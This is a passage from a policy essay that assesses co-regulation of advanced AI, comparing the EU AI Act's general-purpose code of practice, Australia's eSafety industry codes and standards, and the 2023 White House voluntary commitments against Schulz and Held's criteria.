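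OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has indicated that it may take adherence into account when it sets fines. This protection is weaker than the "protection shield" in German youth protection, because the Commission can still decide that a signatory has broken the law. Signing also doesn't cover businesses that build products on a signatory's model, which have to meet their own duties under the Act.

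Although Meta refused, it still has to show the Commission by other means that it meets the same statutory duties. The effect resembles a black sheep rule, except that Meta chose direct supervision.

Under the fallback power in Article 56 of the Act, the Commission could set common rules of its own if the code was not ready by August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The Commission judged the code adequate that August, so it had no reason to use the power then. Even so, the Act follows the code model more closely here than the Digital Services Act, which has no such power.

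For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has allowed it to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The arrangement counts as co-regulation under the Hans-Bredow-Institut's 2006 criteria. The Act provides the legal connection, the fines provide the power, and the companies keep real discretion in their frameworks. The third criterion, which requires those subject to the rules to do at least part of the work themselves, is the doubtful one. Independent drafting alone would probably not meet it, but the companies' own frameworks do.

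### Where the regulator has used its fallback power

Australia, where Schulz and Held did much of their fieldwork, has gone further with the code model. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their part of the internet. The eSafety Commissioner can register a code if it gives the community appropriate safeguards, and can otherwise set a binding standard. She can direct any company in the sector to follow a registered code, even if the company did not help write it.

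In June 2023 the Commissioner accepted five codes on the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. She refused two others, one for messaging services and one for a broad group of websites, apps and file storage services. She also held back the code for search engines because companies had begun to build generative AI into search since it was drafted. The industry rewrote that code, and she registered it in September.

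She wrote standards herself to replace the two refused codes, and these took effect in December 2024. The standard for websites and apps covers generative AI services with a high risk of producing such material, as well as platforms that distribute AI models. Further industry codes, registered in 2025, require providers of AI companion chatbots to protect children from sexual and other harmful content.

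The search code is more encouraging for Schulz and Held, since the industry improved its draft after the regulator showed she would refuse one. But the Australian regulators had a fairly easy task, because hardly anyone disputes that child sexual abuse material is harmful, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

### The White House commitments

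The United States has taken a looser approach. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external testing of their models before release.

The external testing resembles the supervision model, but the commitments gave no regulator the power to set guidelines for the tests or to act on the results.

The voluntary commitments to the White House create procedures and serve a public goal. They fail the fifth of the 2006 criteria because they are informal, with no statute or binding contract connecting them to state regulation. They probably also fail the seventh, since the government appears to have relied on publicity and persuasion. In Hoffmann-Riem's terms, they may belong with the commitments that firms make to avoid state sanctions.

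Such commitments could still become co-regulation if the state later became involved, for instance by passing a law that penalised companies for skipping the external tests.

Without such a law, they have the weakness that *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies in self-regulation by AI providers. An industry body can bind its members, but not a company that stays out or someone who modifies a freely downloadable model. The paper rates four ways of governing AI in use and finds self-regulation the weakest, partly because some safeguards need a trusted third party to vouch for them. External testers could do this if they were independent of the companies.

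### Testing the conditions of 2002

Advanced AI clearly meets two of Schulz and Held's conditions: it changes fast, and the state has too little information about it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act builds the uncertainty about "systemic risk" into the law as a flexible category instead of resolving it. Somebody has to decide what that category covers and keep revising it. Developers see how their models behave before any official does, and a regulator who wrote detailed testing rules without their help would risk writing them for outdated models.

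This argument assumes that firms know things the state does not. This was true of television, but AI developers share some of the state's ignorance. Dreyer and Schulz noted in 2018 that a learning system can become so unpredictable that even its developer cannot tell what result an input will produce. Although a code cannot include knowledge that nobody has, the argument still holds because developers know far more than the Commission.

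Users are also less able to spot violations than customers in other industries. The Australian supermarket code relies on customers to notice wrong prices. But a rejected job applicant sees only one decision, and someone whose bank was hacked with the help of an AI model may never learn that a model was involved. Complaints will reveal too little, so a code for AI needs inspectors with access to the systems.

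Because there are few leading AI developers, a code of conduct is easier to negotiate and monitor. But they compete hard, and a company that spends three more months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. According to Schulz and Held, self-regulation failed among Australian telephone networks because their interests were opposed. AI developers' interests partly overlap, since a disaster caused by one would probably bring harsh rules for all. They also share an interest in a code too expensive for newcomers to follow, but competition law exists to prevent this kind of agreement.

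The most serious objection is that protection from mass casualties is probably one of the fundamental goals that Schulz and Held left to direct state control. Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that the legislature has set this goal by statute and left only the methods to the companies. This reply is convincing for the design of tests, where the companies' knowledge matters most, but much less so for the level of acceptable risk. Under the code, a company that profits from releasing a model is the first to judge how much danger to the public is tolerable, and the Commission then has to find the expertise to contradict it.
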